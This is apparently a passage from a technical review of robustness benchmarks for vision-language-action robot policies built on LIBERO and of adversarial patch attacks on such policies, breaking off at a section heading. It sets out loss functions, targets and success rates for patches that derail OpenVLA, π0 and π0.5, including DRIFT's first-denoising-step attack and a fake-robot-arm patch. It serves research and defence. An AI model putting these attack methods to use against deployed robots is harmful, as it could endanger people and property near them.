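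Jiang and colleagues calculated how large the gap between two averages must be to be statistically significant regardless of the individual outcomes. The gap was large enough for only 19.8 percent of claimed new best scores on LIBERO. Many of the others may be real improvements, but nobody can tell from the averages alone, so the team asks benchmark designers to require researchers to report the outcome of every run.

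### Three benchmarks built on LIBERO

Today's tests extend an idea used in The Colosseum, a 2024 benchmark by Pumacay, Singh and colleagues that automatically generated altered scenes in another simulator, RLBench. According to a comparison by Fei and colleagues, it varied the layout, background, lighting and camera, but not the robot's starting pose, the instruction or image noise. LIBERO-Plus varies all seven. LIBERO-MOR and LIBERO-VPro (2026) start from the same 40 LIBERO tasks but differ in what they disturb and when.

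| | LIBERO-Plus | LIBERO-MOR | LIBERO-VPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbances | 7 dimensions, 21 components | 22, in 5 domains | 12 categories, 96 settings |
| Size | 10,030 task variants | 93,800 runs | about 196,000 runs |
| How strength is set | by how many of four reference models succeed | three fixed physical settings | varies by category, e.g. share of the target hidden |
| Models in the main test | 10, including variants | 7 | 6, of which 3 are world action models |
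| Main strength | breadth of scenes | matched runs at graded strengths | disturbances during the run |

Fei and colleagues first generated 14,000 candidates, 500 for each combination of suite and dimension. They ran several common models on them, removed the variants that all or most of the models solved, and balanced the rest. The filter changed the scores less than one might expect. OpenVLA-OFT's score fell from 37.2 to 31.9 percent for altered starting poses and rose from 92.4 to 93.3 percent for new backgrounds.

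They then sorted the remaining variants into five levels. Level 1 holds variants that OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-FAST and UniVLA all solved, level 2 those that three of the four solved, and so on down to level 5, which none of them solved. The levels therefore measure how hard a variant was for these four models, not how dim the scene was or how far the camera moved. By definition, the four models' average success on the runs used for sorting falls with each level, from 75 percent at level 2 to 25 percent at level 4, for example. The levels are more informative for a model that wasn't used in the sorting, although a new model with different weaknesses may find some level 5 variants easy.

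Chen and colleagues set the strengths in physical units instead. For example, the three settings are quality 90, 50 and 20 for JPEG compression, and 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 radians for noise in the joint readings. They test each model on 40 tasks with 22 disturbances, three strengths and five random seeds, for a total of 13,200 disturbed runs. A further 200 clean runs, one for each pair of task and seed, serve as the reference for all 66 combinations of disturbance and strength. Only one disturbance is active at a time, so a drop in success should be traceable to it.

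The overall score weights each of the 22 disturbances equally. Ten involve vision and only two involve the environment, so vision makes up 45 percent of the average. If the five domains counted equally, π0.5 would score 66.3 percent instead of 62.7. Neither weighting reflects how often these faults happen on a working robot, so the overall score measures average-case robustness under a distribution of faults that the designers chose for simplicity.

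*LIBERO-VPro* focuses on disturbances during a run. It can hide an object only around the time of the grasp, freeze or delay one camera while the other stays current, or edit one view so that it contradicts the other. A newer benchmark, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), also includes disturbances during a run and combines them with scene changes made beforehand.

High success with a delayed camera in LIBERO-VPro is a good result, but high success with the target hidden is ambiguous, because the policy may have inferred where the object was or may never have needed to see it. LIBERO-VPro marks such categories as diagnostic, to be read together with control conditions. However, it also averages all the categories that the six models share into one overall score, which mixes scores where higher is better with scores where it may not be. That overall score ranges from 56.4 percent for OpenVLA-OFT to 67.3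 percent for the world action model LingBot-VA.

In one control that bears directly on object identification, the experimenters moved the target and put a different object, the distractor, in its usual place. π0.5's success rate fell from 97.2 percent in undisturbed runs to 22.3 percent. When the distractor merely shared the target's colour and stood elsewhere, the rate was still 93.0 percent. The experimenters also recorded whether the gripper touched the target, the distractor, both or neither. It touched only the distractor in many more runs when the distractor stood in the target's usual place. These contact records are stronger evidence of a wrong choice of object than any success rate, and they agree with the positional bias found in the earlier tests with moved targets.

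A second pair of conditions is harder to interpret. In one, a container that is normally open starts closed, so the robot has to open it first. In the other, the container is open but the image shows it as both open and closed. π0.5 succeeded in 64.8 percent of runs with the closed container and in 97.1 percent with the ambiguous image. *LIBERO-VPro* concludes that changing the plan is harder for these models than reading an unclear image. But a policy that never checked whether the container was open would also do well with the ambiguous image and badly with the closed container. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether π0.5 saw the closed lid and had no plan for it, or ignored it.

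### When two disturbances combine

Disturbances can occur together, as in a kitchen that is both dim and cluttered. Fei and colleagues tested whether two disturbances together do more harm than their separate effects imply by running OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each of six disturbances and under every pair of them.

Write $s_{00}$ for the success rate without either disturbance, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ for the rates with one of them, and $s_{11}$ for the rate with both. The measure first divides each rate by the sum of all four, which gives the shares $p_{00}$, $p_{10}$, $p_{01}$ and $p_{11}$. If all four conditions had equally many runs, $p_{11}$ would be the fraction of all successes that occurred under both disturbances. The "compositionality gap" is the covariance of the two disturbances among the successful runs:

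$$\Delta = p_{11} - (p_{10}+p_{11})(p_{01}+p_{11}) = p_{00}\,p_{11} - p_{10}\,p_{01}$$

The second form, which follows because the four shares add up to 1, makes the measure easier to understand. The gap is zero exactly when

$$\frac{s_{11}}{s_{00}} = \frac{s_{10}}{s_{00}}\times\frac{s_{01}}{s_{00}}$$

that is, when the relative robustness under both disturbances is the product of the two separate values. A negative gap means that the pair does more harm than this.

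New backgrounds and a moved camera have the largest effect. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 85.75 percent of runs with a new background, 57.30 percent with a moved camera and 37.70 percent with both. If the 97.1 percent from the main experiment is taken as the undisturbed success rate, relative robustness is 88.3 percent for the new background and 59.0 percent for the moved camera. Their product is 52.1 percent, which corresponds to a success rate of 50.6 percent. The observed rate with both changes was 13 points lower, and $\Delta$ is about −0.016.

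With the same undisturbed rate, the gap is negative for all 15 pairs. A chi-square test, which checks whether counts depart from independence by more than chance would explain, gave a p-value below 0.05 for 12 of them. The other three pair lighting with a changed layout, a new background or a different starting pose. Testing disturbances one at a time therefore makes OpenVLA-OFT look more robust than it is.

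Whether a pair of changes does more harm than its parts depends on how the expected success rate is calculated. If the losses in percentage points added up, a moved camera and a noisy image would leave a success rate of 31.7 percent. The observed rate was 36.7 percent, so by this measure the pair did less harm than expected, although its compositionality gap is negative. Multiplying the success rates is the more sensible default, because adding the losses can predict a success rate below zero, as it does for a moved camera with a changed starting pose.

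Fei and colleagues take the negative gaps as a sign that the model's internal representations are entangled. But a negative gap can also arise from pooling different tasks. For example, a new background might always make a policy fail on one half of the tasks, and a moved camera might always make it fail on the other half. Each disturbance alone would leave 50 percent success and both together would leave none, below the 25 percent expected if their effects were independent, even though the two never interact within any task. Breaking down the results by task could distinguish these explanations.

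*Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) extends testing from pairs of disturbances to six at once: camera, lighting, starting pose, image noise, errors in the executed movements and rewording of the instruction. Its main comparison tests six policies on the same 400 configurations, each with the six disturbances applied separately and then all together. The scenes and settings are fixed before any policy runs, so a difference between policies cannot come from one getting easier scenes.

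### Nearly equal losses from unrelated disturbances

The scores for the mildest disturbances in LIBERO-MOR are surprisingly low. JPEG compression at quality 90 is hard to see, yet GR00T-N1.7 fell from 95 to 61.5 percent under it. At quality 20, where the damage is obvious, it scored 65.0 percent. It also scored 61.5 percent with a mildly paraphrased instruction, 62.5 percent with slight random errors in the executed movements, and 66.0 percent with faint noise in the image.

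Chance cannot explain the gap between the disturbed and clean scores. The Wilson interval for 61.5 percent of 200 runs is 55 to 68 percent, and the interval for the clean score is 91 to 97 percent. The disturbances act on the image, the text and the motors, so it would be a strange coincidence if each one on its own lowered GR00T's score by about 30 points. More plausibly, the disturbed runs shared some handicap that the clean runs did not have.

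π0.5 gives a hint of what it might be. It scored 97 percent in clean runs but 74.5 percent with mild compression, 74.0 percent with faint image noise and 76.0 percent with slightly wrong joint readings. The Long suite makes up a quarter of the tasks, so if π0.5 solved nearly all of the shorter tasks and almost none of the long ones, it would score about 75 percent. LIBERO-MOR's short time limit of 220 steps would hit the long tasks hardest.

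The printed results do not settle whether the time limit is the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues report the scores by suite only in separate data files. The overall totals are evidence against this explanation. In the clean runs, π0.5 succeeded 194 times out of 200. The shorter suites account for at most 150 of those successes, so it must have completed at least 44 of its 50 long runs, supposedly under the same limit. With five distractor objects on the table, it succeeded in 93 percent of runs, which requires at least 36 successful long runs. The limit could still matter if mild disturbances slow the arm just enough to push long tasks past step 220, or if the limit was not the same for all runs.

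In LIBERO-Plus, which provides an outside comparison, OpenVLA-OFT lost 15.6 points when a language model rewrote the instructions, often elaborately. In LIBERO-MOR, it lost 31.5 points when each word had a 20 percent chance of being replaced by a synonym. The tests use different wordings, so the comparison is loose, but it supports the same conclusion.

An easy check would be to run the same software with the disturbance strength set to zero, much as tests of adversarial patches use a plain patch as a control. If GR00T scored about 66 percent in such runs, its disturbed scores should be divided by 66 rather than 95, which would raise its overall relative robustness from 60 to about 87 percent. Until someone runs this check, the absolute drops in LIBERO-MOR are doubtful. Comparisons between strengths of the same disturbance, such as GR00T's fall from 66.0 to 31.5 percent as the camera shakes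 harder, are safer because a handicap common to all disturbed runs would affect both figures.

### What a high LIBERO score proves

Relative robustness divides by the clean score, so its meaning also depends on what the clean score measures. Jiang and colleagues built a deliberately simple policy of about 90 million parameters from the image encoder DINOv2 and a small network that outputs actions. The policy has no language encoder and was not pretrained on robot data. It receives a code that identifies the task within the suite instead of an instruction.

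This policy scored 99.0 percent on Spatial, 100 on Object, 98.8 on Goal and 92.4 on Long. These scores are within one point of the best published results on the first three suites and 6.4 points behind on Long. The comparison somewhat favours the simple policy, because the researchers trained it separately for each suite and reported the best of several saved versions. Still, a policy can reach a top score on LIBERO without reading the instruction. On RoboTwin 2.0, a two-armed benchmark with much more varied scenes, the same design scored only 60.4 percent, while the best result was 95.8.

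π0.5 and GR00T may well be able to recognise objects, and Jiang and colleagues state that a capable policy would also score well. But if a policy earned its clean score through habits that fit LIBERO's narrow scenes, a drop under disturbance may show that those habits no longer fit, rather than that the disturbance has destroyed an ability to recognise the target.

A drop in score can come from weak generalisation to new conditions or from overfitting to the benchmark itself. LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO change scenes in ways that the training data did not cover, so poor scores on them may reflect weak generalisation. A test for overfitting to the benchmark must keep its changes within the training range. On CALVIN, where the robot carries out chains of five tasks, the official test always places the blocks in the same positions, though the training data varied them. When researchers drew new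 positions from the training range, the model X-VLA completed an average of 3.14 tasks per chain instead of 4.17. On LIBERO, redrawing the starting scenes with the official method changed the success rates of three policies by less than one percentage point over 10,000 runs each. Those policies had not memorised the particular test scenes, although the official method produces little variety between scenes.

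Training data that closely resembles the test can also raise a score. On SimplerEnv, which simulates real robot set-ups, Jiang and colleagues trained a separate 22-million-parameter policy for each task, using 120 scripted demonstrations recorded in the test environment. Together these policies scored 94.8 percent, one point below X-VLA, which has 900 million parameters and much broader training. Robustness scores call for the same caution when they result from training on the disturbances used in the test.

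### Agreement with real robots

Simulated robustness is useful only if it predicts performance on a real arm. LIBERO-VPro tested this with 200 runs on a Franka Research 3 arm, using π0.5 and the world action model LaWAM. Each model attempted two tasks, running each task ten times without a disturbance and ten times under each of four disturbances.

The results followed the same broad pattern. Without a disturbance, π0.5 succeeded in every run and LaWAM in eight of ten. When a distractor took the target's usual place, π0.5 succeeded in one of ten attempts to pick up and place an object and in none of ten attempts to move a box across the table. LaWAM failed every attempt at both tasks. With the third-person image blacked out, the two models together succeeded in one of 40 runs.

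Delayed images gave a less consistent result. In simulation, π0.5 succeeded in 21 percent of runs when the third-person camera's images were out of date. On the real arm, with that camera one planning cycle behind, it succeeded in two of ten pick-and-place runs but all ten runs of the box task. The simulated average also includes frozen images and replays of old ones, so it isn't directly comparable with the real-arm results. Ten trials also give only a rough estimate of the size of an effect, since even zero successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of up to 28 percent.

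Larger comparisons exist for tasks without visual disturbances. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the physics simulator with a neural network that generates the next camera image from the robot's action. It tested eight policies this way, with GPT-4o judging the results. The resulting ranking closely matched that of RoboArena, a leaderboard based on tests with real robots, and the match improved with more trials. However, a simulator that ranks policies correctly may still not reproduce how much a shadow or a patch harms each one, because the harm depends on image details that may not affect the ranking.

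*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) describes a design better suited to testing disturbances. It sets up the same nine table-top tasks in simulation and on a real robot, matching appearance, action format and success criteria as closely as possible. It then applies the same kinds of change to both, including changes in blur, contrast and the colour of the light. With enough runs per condition, researchers can use this design to compare how much each disturbance lowers performance in simulation and on the real robot.

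## How adversarial patches are made and what they disrupt

The adversarial patch dates from 2017 and first targeted image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole photograph. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) put a printed sticker on a table next to a banana. The classifier VGG16 labelled the scene "banana" with 97 percent confidence before the sticker was added and "toaster" with 99 percent confidence afterwards.

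Earlier attacks had mostly changed every pixel of one particular image by an amount too small to see. The sticker was conspicuous but covered only a small area, and it worked in scenes not used to design it. An ordinary picture of a toaster at the same size was much less effective, so the effect depended on the optimised pattern and not just on looking like a toaster.

Brown and colleagues think the patch exploits the way classifiers learn. A photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so the network learns to favour whatever stands out most, and the patch stands out more than any real object. They expected a patch to do less harm to an object detector, which labels each object separately. A VLA is like a classifier here because it computes a single movement from the whole image.

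### The general formula

To design a patch, an attacker needs a set of images and a loss $\mathcal{L}$, a number that is high when the model's output is bad. The task is then to find the pattern with the highest average loss:

$$\boldsymbol{\delta}^* = \arg\max_{\boldsymbol{\delta}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x},\,l,\,t}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(A(\boldsymbol{\delta},\mathbf{x},l,t),\,c)\big)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{\text{area}(\boldsymbol{\delta})}{\text{area}(\mathbf{x})}\le\rho$$

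The operator $A$ applies a transformation $t$, such as rotation or resizing, to the patch $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ and pastes it into the image $\mathbf{x}$ at position $l$. The model $f$ also receives the instruction $c$. The largest share of the image that the patch may cover is $\rho$. The 2017 attack had no instruction, and its loss was the log-probability of "toaster". Some attackers instead minimise a loss with the opposite sign.

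The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over images, positions and transformations, which the computer approximates by drawing a few of them at random each time it adjusts the patch. Suppose a pattern works only if one of its stripes falls on the border between two image squares. If the attacker always pasted the patch in the same place, this pattern would score well. With random positions, the stripe would usually miss the border, so the pattern would score badly and the optimisation would move towards one that still works when shifted.

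Brown and colleagues note that a patch needs far more area to work in any image and position than in one known image. In one earlier attack, changing a single pixel fooled a classifier on most 32 by 32 images, but the attacker had to choose that pixel separately for each image. A patch with a high average can still have no effect in some positions, and the average covers only the kinds of variation that the attacker thought to include.

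### When the output is a movement

An attack on a classifier succeeds as soon as the label changes, but a robot can often complete its task even when an attack changes the model's output. In OpenVLA, for example, a shift to the neighbouring action bin changes the value by only about 0.007 on a scale from −1 to 1, so a robot reaching for a mug would still reach it.

A robot also takes many images during a task, and a patch that stays in view affects all of them, so small errors can add up. The attacks described here maximise the error on each recorded image separately, rather than optimising the accumulated effect directly. They use this per-image loss as a stand-in for task failure because measuring failure itself would require a full simulated run for every small change to the patch.

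Some researchers report the action error alongside the failure rate. One measure of this error, normalised action discrepancy, is the distance between the model's action and a reference action, as a percentage of the largest possible distance.

### Attacks on the action itself

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, attacked OpenVLA with three losses that act on its output. Their action-error loss pushes each number in the movement towards the end of its range that is furthest from the demonstrated value:

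$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{error}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_i \big(y^i_{\text{soft}} - y^i_{\text{far}}\big)^2$$

Here $y^i_{\text{far}}$ is the far end of the range for the $i$-th number, and $y^i_{\text{soft}}$ is the average of all 256 bin values, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each bin. The attacker minimises this loss. Unlike an ordinary misclassification loss, this loss distinguishes a large error from a shift to the next bin.

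The action-direction loss uses only the three numbers for the hand's position:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{direction}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\cos(\mathbf{y}',\mathbf{y}) + \frac{\beta}{\lVert\mathbf{y}'-\mathbf{y}\rVert}\right]$$

The cosine falls as the movement with the patch, $\mathbf{y}'$, turns away from the demonstrated movement $\mathbf{y}$, and the fraction falls as the two move apart. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each term. With the targeted loss, the attacker chooses a value for one or more of the numbers and raises the probability that the model outputs it:

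$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_i \log p_i\big(y^i_{\text{target}}\big)$$

Wang and colleagues tested the four versions of OpenVLA that its developers had trained for the four LIBERO suites, with 500 runs per suite. The patch covered 5 percent of the image and did not hide the robot or any object. The researchers designed some patches using LIBERO images and others using BridgeData V2, a collection of about 60,000 recordings of real robots. The table shows average failure rates in percent for attacks on the three position numbers.

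| Patch | Designed on LIBERO images | Designed on real-robot images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| Random noise | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| Ordinary misclassification loss | 99.5 | 78.8 |
| Action error | 100 | 100 |
| Action direction | 89.7 | 70.7 |

Random noise raised the failure rate by only five percentage points, so the optimised pattern caused nearly all the harm. An ordinary misclassification loss was almost as effective as the action-error loss on LIBERO images. However, the action-error loss produced larger errors, with an average action discrepancy of 17.9 percent compared with 11.4 percent.

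Two later teams repeated the action-error attack on the same model, with different results. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, designed patches on LIBERO images and measured failure rates of 92.5 to 99.6 percent, close to the original result. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Hijack*, designed patches on real-robot images and measured failure rates of 28.4 to 49.4 percent, hardly more than the 24.6 to 48.6 percent with random noise. Wang and colleagues report 100 percent, and Fu and colleagues' shorter optimisation may explain part of the gap. So far, the 100 percent figure is well supported only for patches designed on the simulator's own images.

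Wang and colleagues also ran 100 trials on a real UR10e arm with one fixed camera, using tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate. With the action-error patch, the policy failed in about 43 percent of them (Wilson interval 34 to 53 percent). They included only tasks that the policy could complete without the patch, but a policy that completes a task once may still fail the next time. They report no trials on the real arm with a plain sticker, so it is unclear how many of the failures would have happened anyway.

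### Wrong movements or wrong objects?

The targeted attack is the best clue to what these patches disrupt. When Wang and colleagues set a target value such as 0.5 or −1 for the first position number, the model's output differed from the target by 0.05 to 0.13 on average. A patch can therefore largely control part of a movement, whatever object the instruction names.

Wang and colleagues also tried to force each of the seven numbers in the model's action to zero, one at a time. Targeting any of the position numbers caused failure in more than 99 percent of simulated runs, but targeting the rotation about the x-axis caused failure in only 67.6 percent. They explain that some tasks, such as grasping a bowl, don't need this rotation. This fits the idea that the patch corrupts part of the movement, and the task fails when it needs that part.

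The results by suite don't quite fit this explanation. Every task in the Spatial suite involves picking up a bowl, yet the patch aimed at this supposedly unnecessary rotation made 94 percent of runs there fail. The patch probably disturbed more than the number it targeted, perhaps because it damaged the visual features on which all seven numbers depend. If so, the policy may also have lost track of the bowl. Wang and colleagues measured task completion and action error but did not count approaches to the wrong object, so their results show that the patch corrupted the robot's movement but not whether it caused misrecognition.

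### Attacks on image features and their link to words

Xu and colleagues attacked an earlier stage of the model. Their embedding disruption patch attack (EDPA) uses only the encoders that turn the image and the instruction into lists of numbers, so the attacker does not need the language model's parameters or any knowledge of the robot's movements.

Let $\mathbf{p}_i$ be the list of numbers for square $i$ of the undisturbed image, $\mathbf{p}'_i$ the list for the same square when the patch is present, and $\mathbf{w}_j$ the list for word $j$ of the instruction. The alignment loss measures how much the patch changes the similarity between squares and words:

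$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big|\cos(\mathbf{p}_i,\mathbf{w}_j)-\cos(\mathbf{p}'_i,\mathbf{w}_j)\big|$$

If the squares that show the bowl were similar to the word "bowl", for example, a patch can raise the loss by weakening that similarity. The feature loss ignores the words and compares the image with itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{feature}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(\mathbf{p}_i,\mathbf{p}'_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(\cos(\mathbf{p}_i,\mathbf{p}'_j)/\tau\big)}$$

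The fraction can be read as the probability of correctly matching a square's original features to the same square in the patched image. $\tau$ controls how sharply the matching separates similar squares. The loss is high when the features have changed so much that this matching fails. The attacker maximises a weighted sum of the two losses.

Xu and colleagues tested three models on all four LIBERO suites, with 500 runs per suite and three repetitions. The patch again covered about 5 percent of the image. The table gives average failure rates in percent, calculated from their results for each suite.

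| Model | No patch | Random noise | EDPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3 | 46.7 | 100 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8 | 14.3 | 64.8 |
| π0 | 14.7 | 19.4 | 46.1 |

In tests by Xu and colleagues, a patch of random noise raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 21 points, compared with five in tests by Wang and colleagues. The patch's position may explain the difference, since Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their patch could sometimes cover important objects. Any noisy square of that size could therefore have caused more than a quarter of the harm to OpenVLA in their tests.

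OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also receive a wrist image. The researchers pasted a separate patch into each camera's image for these models because they could not calculate where one sticker would appear in both views. The test therefore shows how the models respond to two altered images rather than to a single sticker on the table.

### Does EDPA break object identification?

OpenVLA's attention maps show one way EDPA could cause the model to act on the wrong object. In unaltered images, attention from the instruction's words went mainly to the arm and prominent objects. With the EDPA patch, it went mostly to the patch in both the first and last layers, while random noise changed it little. However, the maps cover only a few sample words, and a high attention weight does not prove that the information affects the movement.

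The scores by suite are weak evidence that EDPA breaks the link between words and image. Such a break should do the most harm on the Goal suite, where the scene alone does not determine the task, and EDPA did harm OpenVLA-OFT most there. It caused failure in 80.8 percent of runs on Goal, compared with 5.1 percent for random noise. On Object, EDPA caused failure in 52.3 percent of runs and random noise in 15.9 percent.

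π0 does not show this pattern. Its failure rate rose by 27 points over random noise on Goal and by 35 on Object. Its failure rate also increased as the attackers gave the feature loss more weight relative to the alignment loss, so general damage to the image features seems to matter more for π0 than the link to the words. Such damage could lead to a wrong choice of object, a poor estimate of its position or a meaningless movement, and the failure rates do not separate these outcomes.

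### A false robot arm

Many of the patches by Wang and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues looked like parts of a robot arm, with visible joints, although neither group used a loss that rewarded this. Xu and colleagues suspect that the vision encoder overfits to the arm because the third-person camera shows it in every training image. They point out that π0, whose early training included wrist images, was harder to attack than OpenVLA-OFT, which received them only in later training. But the two models differ in many other ways, including their action heads.

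Fu and colleagues based an attack on this observation. OpenVLA outputs movements relative to the hand's current position but receives no joint readings, so it must infer that position from the image. If the network mistakes the patch for the arm, it will plan each movement from the wrong starting point. The hand may then miss the mug even though the network has correctly identified the mug and located it in the image.

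Their loss has two parts, and the attacker minimises the sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_i W_i\cos(\mathbf{z}'_i,\mathbf{z}_i)}{\sum_i W_i} + \lambda\left(1-\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{j\in\Omega}\cos(\mathbf{z}'_j,\mathbf{v}_{\text{arm}})\right)$$

$\mathbf{z}_i$ and $\mathbf{z}'_i$ are the features of square $i$ without and with the patch. Minimising the suppression term on the left makes the patched image's features differ from the original ones, especially in squares that get a lot of the encoder's attention and so have a high weight $W_i$. The injection term on the right makes the features of the squares under the patch, $\Omega$, resemble $\mathbf{v}_{\text{arm}}$, the average features of the real arm. The constant $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. The optimisation alternates between this injection term and one that makes the patch's features resemble those of words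 such as "robot" and "claw".

On the version of OpenVLA trained for the Spatial suite, a patch covering 5 percent of the image raised the failure rate from 16 to 100 percent over 500 runs, while random noise raised it to 26.8 percent. Fu and colleagues also used each of four versions of UniVLA to design patches. Tested on the same version used to design them, these patches raised failure rates from 2.4–7.0 percent to 63.8–100 percent.

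A picture of a robot arm that was not optimised to exploit the network provides better evidence for their theory than any of these attacks, because its effect probably came from its resemblance to an arm. With the picture, OpenVLA failed in 66.2 percent of runs on Spatial and 44.4 percent on Object, compared with 26.8 and 27.4 percent with random noise. The effect was much smaller on Goal, where the failure rate was 28.8 percent with the picture and 24.6 percent with noise.

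Fu and colleagues think that VLAs in general need to locate the arm visually, but their control results support this only for OpenVLA. Compared with random noise, the arm picture raised the failure rate by less than three percentage points in three of the four UniVLA models and by about eight in the fourth. It also had little effect on CronusVLA, which uses several successive images.

The suppression term makes the optimised attack harder to interpret. Its weights run from 1 to 3, so every square contributes to it, and the attention maps for undisturbed images highlight the target object as well as the arm. The patch may therefore erase the mug's features as well as the arm's. When Fu and colleagues removed the suppression term, the patches had almost no effect on UniVLA. They conclude that the real arm has to disappear from the network's features before a false one can replace it, but the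 loss of the target's features could also explain this result.

These explanations predict different paths for the hand. If OpenVLA mistakes the patch's position for its hand's position, moving the patch to the left should turn the planned movement to the right by a calculable amount. If the patch mainly prevents OpenVLA from detecting the target, the planned movement should not depend on the patch's position in this way. Failure rates and attention maps cannot distinguish these cases.

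### Flow matching and the first denoising step

Flow-matching models such as π0 have a reputation for withstanding visual disturbances. *RobustVLA* (2025) compared π0 with π0-FAST, a token-based variant that shares its vision-language backbone. π0's advantage grew as disturbances to the camera images and the actions became stronger. *RobustVLA* attributes this to the way π0 generates its actions. The EDPA results also seem consistent with this, since π0 failed less often under attack than the other two models.

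Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, argue that this robustness is largely an illusion, because earlier attacks ignored how these models build up a movement. At each of π0's ten steps from noise to movement, the network computes a velocity, which gives the direction and size of the shift. Their loss compares only the first velocity with and without the patch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRIFT}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \mathbf{v}_\theta(\epsilon,\tilde{\mathbf{o}})-\mathbf{v}_\theta(\epsilon,\mathbf{o})\big\rVert^2$$

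The network $\mathbf{v}_\theta$ receives the noise $\epsilon$ and the observation $\mathbf{o}$, which includes the images, the instruction and the joint readings. The observation $\tilde{\mathbf{o}}$ is $\mathbf{o}$ with the patch added to the wrist image. The attacker maximises the difference between the network's outputs for $\mathbf{o}$ and $\tilde{\mathbf{o}}$.

The training objective makes it clearer what this loss attacks. The network learns to predict $\mathbf{A}-\epsilon$, the difference between a demonstrated action chunk and the noise. At the first step its input is pure noise, which carries no information about the right chunk, so the best possible prediction is the average chunk for that observation minus the noise:

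$$\mathbf{v}_\theta(\epsilon,\mathbf{o}) \approx \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{A}\mid\mathbf{o}]-\epsilon$$

The noise cancels in the difference between the two velocities, so DRIFT maximises roughly the distance between the average movements the model would predict with and without the patch. This makes it closer to an action-error attack than it first appears, but it acts on the model's first rough estimate of the movement, not the finished one.

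For π0, Tae and Lee placed a patch over the gripper in the wrist image, covering 2 percent of that image, and left the third-person image unchanged. The gripper always appears in the same part of the wrist view, so they averaged over recorded images but not over positions. For π0.5, they used a patch covering 8 percent. They ran each of the 40 LIBERO tasks ten times and repeated the attacks with three random seeds. The table shows how much each patch reduced success, as a percentage of the original success, which is 100 percent minus the relative robustness.

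| Patch | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Action error | 13.2 | 30.5 |
| EDPA | 25.3 | 1.5 |
| DRIFT | 99.8 | 99.3 |

Without a patch, π0 succeeded in 95.0 percent of runs and π0.5 in 97.3 percent. The smaller EDPA patch was ineffective against π0, so the EDPA figure for π0 comes from the larger patch.

On the Object suite, the action-error attack cut π0.5's original success rate by an average of 33.0 percent, with a standard deviation of 47.4 points over the three seeds. One patch that broke every task and two that broke almost none would give these numbers. An attack on the finished action can evidently defeat π0.5 too, but the optimisation seldom finds a patch that works.

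### Why one step works better than several

Tae and Lee found that their attack on π0 was weaker when the loss covered several early steps than when it covered only the first, though they had expected it to be at least as strong. The attack eliminated 99.8 percent of the model's successes with one step, 77.5 percent with three and 79.7 percent with five. Targeting any one of the first six steps worked almost perfectly, while targeting any one of the last four had almost no effect.

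The researchers attribute the weaker results to conflicting gradients. The gradient for a step shows how to change each pixel of the patch to increase the error at that step. The gradients for the first and last steps point in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.35, so adding them cancels some of the change. After the researchers removed the conflicting parts, the attacks on three and five steps eliminated 100 percent of the original success. The attack on all ten steps improved only from 14.9 to 30.9 percent, so conflicting gradients do not seem to be its only problem.

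"Attacking only the first step" describes the loss used to design the patch, but during a run the patch stays in the wrist image and influences all ten steps. In a separate test, Tae and Lee put the patch in the network's input at a single step and used the clean image for the others. An error introduced early shrank at first and then grew about threefold by the end, so an early disturbance can persist even when the later steps use the clean image.

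### Are flow-matching models robust after all?

*RobustVLA* raised the strength of general disturbances, whereas *DRIFT* searched for a pattern that would do the most damage. π0 may have good average-case robustness but almost no worst-case robustness. The random patch in *DRIFT* reduced π0's success by only 3.7 percent, which supports the claim about average-case robustness.

So "largely illusory" is too strong for ordinary disturbances but fair for attackers who have access to the model's parameters. The experiments don't show that flow-matching models are as vulnerable as token models, since Tae and Lee attacked no token model. They also tested only in simulation, by pasting the patch into the image. A printed sticker would vary in shade, sharpness and angle, and they did not average over such changes when designing the patch.

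Tae and Lee also examined how the attacked robot failed in five runs on the Spatial suite. The gripper closed within the first seven control steps, instead of at around step 46, when it would normally have reached the bowl. On average, the hand then moved about 40 centimetres but got no closer than 18.6 centimetres to the object. This "phantom grasp", as they call it, is clear evidence of a corrupted movement, but they do not report that the hand went to a different object.

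The cause could still be a visual mistake. In one task, 28 to 33 percent of the attention from the word "bowl" to the wrist image went to the patch, compared with 1.7 percent to the same area without the patch. The patch also lies over the gripper, near where a bowl appears just before a normal grasp. The network may have closed the fingers because the pattern produced features like those of an object within reach. Random noise in the same place rarely caused failure, so having something there was not enough by itself. A plain picture of a bowl in that spot would be a useful comparison, like the arm picture that Fu and colleagues used. If it also made the gripper close early, the more likely explanation would be that the network mistook the patch for a bowl.

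## Patches against unknown models, chosen objects and real robots

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker had the parameters of the model or its encoders, pasted the pattern into the camera image, and counted any failure by the robot as a success. An attacker outside a laboratory may know little about the robot's model, has to put a physical object in front of its cameras, and may want to disrupt the handling of one particular thing. Researchers have mostly removed the attacker's advantages one or two at a time.

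### Why a patch can work on another model

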